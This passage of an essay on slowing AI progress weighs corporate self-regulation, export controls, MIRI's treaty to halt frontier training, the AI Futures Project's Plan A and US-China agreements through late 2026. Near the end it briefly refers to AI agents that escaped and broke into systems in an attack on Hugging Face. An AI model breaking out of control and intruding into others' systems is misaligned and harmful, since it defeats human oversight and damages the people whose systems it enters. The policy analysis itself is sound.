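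Karpf also argues that the companies shouldn't shape the rules that will bind them, however good their intentions. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Liability would make carelessness more expensive without requiring rivals to agree. Liability works best for harms a company could pay for, but a catastrophe might destroy the company and everyone who could sue it.

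Amodei replies that a successful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

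Amodei has also asked for more than self-regulation. In June, he wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Since the July signatories work for competing companies, they can't all be protecting the same leading company, but they could still share an interest in keeping newcomers out. OpenAI's behaviour is similarly hard to interpret. According to Basu, Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

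Whether a rule protects the leading company depends on the type of rule, not on its supporters' motives. Suppose a company is two months ahead when a law halves everyone's speed. Its nearest rival now needs four months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. If the law instead stops everyone at a fixed level of capability until safety improves, the rival catches up while the leader waits. A leader that accepted this second kind of limit would give its critics much better evidence of good faith.

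## Whether limits in one country would be overtaken abroad

Most limits on speed proposed so far would bind only American companies. The usual objection is that China would then take the lead and takeoff would be no slower. Some supporters of a slowdown share part of this worry. Amodei, for example, rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The objection predicts both that the country imposing limits would lose its lead and that takeoff would be no slower. The first prediction could be right without the second. If Chinese developers overtook American ones but then advanced at half the speed, China would lead, but takeoff would still last longer.

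### What the objection assumes

The argument that limits in one country would be overtaken abroad depends partly on Chinese developers being close behind American ones. In 2026 test results, they trailed by roughly four to ten months. A limit that delays American companies by a few weeks would hardly threaten their lead, but a year's delay could.

Another premise is that China would keep going at full speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a different Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and trying to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting systems sooner. According to the post, the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. If so, China isn't trying to win the race that American limits would slow, though it might join if it saw an opening. A cap that moved American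 chips from research to customers could even help the United States compete on applications.

The objection also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which is the premise its critics mostly attack.

### How far American limits would slow China

The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that the United States should therefore regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. His group's own scenario instead puts an agreement with China first.

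The online essay *America First* finds the reply plausible but poorly tested. It says that Moonshot definitely borrowed something from American models for Kimi K3. But Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies now use, and nobody has a good measure of how much borrowing and invention each contribute.

The table shows how much depends on the pace Chinese developers could keep up without any new American progress to learn from. The first column gives that pace as a share of their current one. The calculations assume that Chinese developers are seven months behind and currently advance as fast as American ones.

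| Independent share of Chinese progress | Position after a limit costs American companies 12 months | Time for China to catch up if American companies stop completely |
|---|---|---|
| All | China leads by 5 months | 7 months |
| Half | The United States leads by 1 month | 14 months |
| A quarter | The United States leads by 4 months | 28 months |

The middle column roughly describes the 15 percent cap on research compute, which its proposers expect to cause a delay of about a year. The United States would keep its lead if the independent share were below about 58 percent. Gan's model of a pause, in which a six-month gap takes 12 months to close, implies an independent share of 50 percent.

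Catching up is also easier than going further. If the share is half and American companies stop, Chinese developers reach the American level after 14 months and then have nobody to copy. Three years after the stop, the best AI in the world has advanced by 11 months of progress, instead of the 36 it would have made without the stop. If Chinese progress is fully independent, it has advanced by 29 months. The claim that takeoff would be no slower is therefore nearly right only if Chinese developers need very little from American ones.

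The reply has weaknesses too. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models for months, so a short American limit might end before it slowed them much. They could also respond by spending more on their own research. The reply would be weaker still once a Chinese company had AI that could do most AI research by itself, because that company would have much less need to copy anyone.

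*America First* suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by slowing the release of new abilities more than their internal progress. Rivals would then have less to distil, but takeoff would continue inside the companies, and much of the slowdown would be lost.

### What export controls change

American export controls make independent Chinese research harder by limiting the supply of chips, although under Gan's square-root assumption a developer with a quarter of the chips still works at half the speed.

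The United States tightened these controls on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. They also need licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The government cited the risk that buyers in those five countries would divert chips.

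A cap on American research would free many chips for customers. Without the rule on remote access, Chinese developers could rent those chips to do the research that American companies had stopped doing.

The Astral Codex Ten post estimates that China can stay within one or two years of the United States if it smuggles in chips and steals American advances, but would otherwise fall four or five years behind. Both figures are larger than the lag that tests showed in 2026. Still, if good enforcement and security could add even half the difference between the two estimates to China's lag, the United States could slow down for a year without losing its lead.

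Export controls could also intensify the race. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. They may also convince American officials that the United States can win outright, and Chinese officials that any proposed slowdown is meant to keep China behind. Rodriguez and Cox list "enforcing or repealing export controls" among the policies Kokotajlo's side would pursue. Smuggling is one reason to avoid half-enforced controls, since smuggled chips are hard to trace and inspectors would have to find them before any later agreement could work.

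### Plan S would halt frontier training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, thinks superintelligence built with current methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, it has drafted a treaty that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries could join later.

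The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and additional training of existing models above 10^23. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, so the ban would cover models trained with a tenth of its compute. Plan S would therefore halt frontier training, although narrow systems for purposes such as medicine could continue with permission.

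Inspectors would check compliance mainly by watching chips. Countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, into monitored facilities. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so someone with a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations.

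Better algorithms would weaken that limit. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in a little over four years 10^24 operations will achieve what 10^26 achieve now. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into much more efficient training and better AI chips. The research restrictions would be far harder to enforce, because a few people can work out an algorithm without a large data centre. MIRI's proposal relies on whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and the two countries' intelligence services.

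A country accused of a breach would have five days to respond. An executive council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. But the council would need unanimous consent, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could block a decision against itself, so each would ultimately have to rely on its own ability to act against the other.

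A country could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice, and the remaining members could use that year to make sure the country no longer had the means to build superintelligence. MIRI's full report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), accepts that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

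### Plan A would raise a shared limit

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a slower takeoff instead of a long halt. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture.
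2. They locate the chips that already exist. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The plan's authors expect to find 98.5 percent.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.
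5. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops at about the level of the best human experts and uses those AIs to work on alignment.

Companies would also publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what was happening. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

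Plan A spreads the growth of AI's abilities over a decade. But the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year for part of the 2030s, so the change would hardly seem gradual to people living through it.

The most likely breach is a secret project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors didn't find. Such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, according to the paper's calculation. Gan's square-root assumption gives a similar answer. With 1.5 percent of the chips, research goes at about an eighth of full speed, so work that would take two years with all of them takes about 16. The secret project could go faster by using everything the open projects published, although the open projects would be improving too.

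A complete breakdown would be more dangerous. Kokotajlo warns that the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute by then, which under Gan's assumption would make research about 3 to 10 times as fast. He proposes that if the agreement fails, countries destroy the data centres built after it was made. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so if the deal collapsed, each country would have to destroy its own chips or risk losing them to its rival's forces.

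This is probably the plan's weakest part. Each government would have to destroy extremely valuable equipment just as a new race began, and might instead try to defend it or move it home beforehand.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### How long an agreement would have to last

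The choice between the plans depends partly on how long the two countries could keep an agreement. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. If an agreement would probably collapse within ten years, Plan A makes better use of the time, because researchers could study stronger models under close supervision. If an agreement could last much longer, or if those stronger models would be too dangerous, Plan S looks better.

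Both countries would also have to accept the terms. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might welcome Plan A because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. This is a strong objection to an agreement under present conditions, but it would be weaker if officials in both countries came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

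Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains how governments would see all the chips but not how they would make decisions. American officials might want to keep the ceiling where it is for another six months while Chinese officials want to raise it. Under MIRI's treaty, major changes need unanimous consent, so the ban would stay in place. Plan A needs a similar rule for disagreements, because the two countries would have to set a new ceiling repeatedly.

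### What the two governments have agreed

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit how fast AI is developed.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, made the first of these agreements at the White House in September. It commits them to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and to a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries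 to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

A hotline between the US and China could be useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems, a quick warning might stop Chinese officials from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the warning would come after the agents had escaped, and the hotline wouldn't delay the next model.

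Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says neither side has explained how this will work.

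These steps could still lead towards a treaty. MIRI's suggested path begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking its own chips. The two governments then set up secure channels between officials, and after that give each other advance notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits on training only after these steps. The hotline resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has publicly promised to give such notice.
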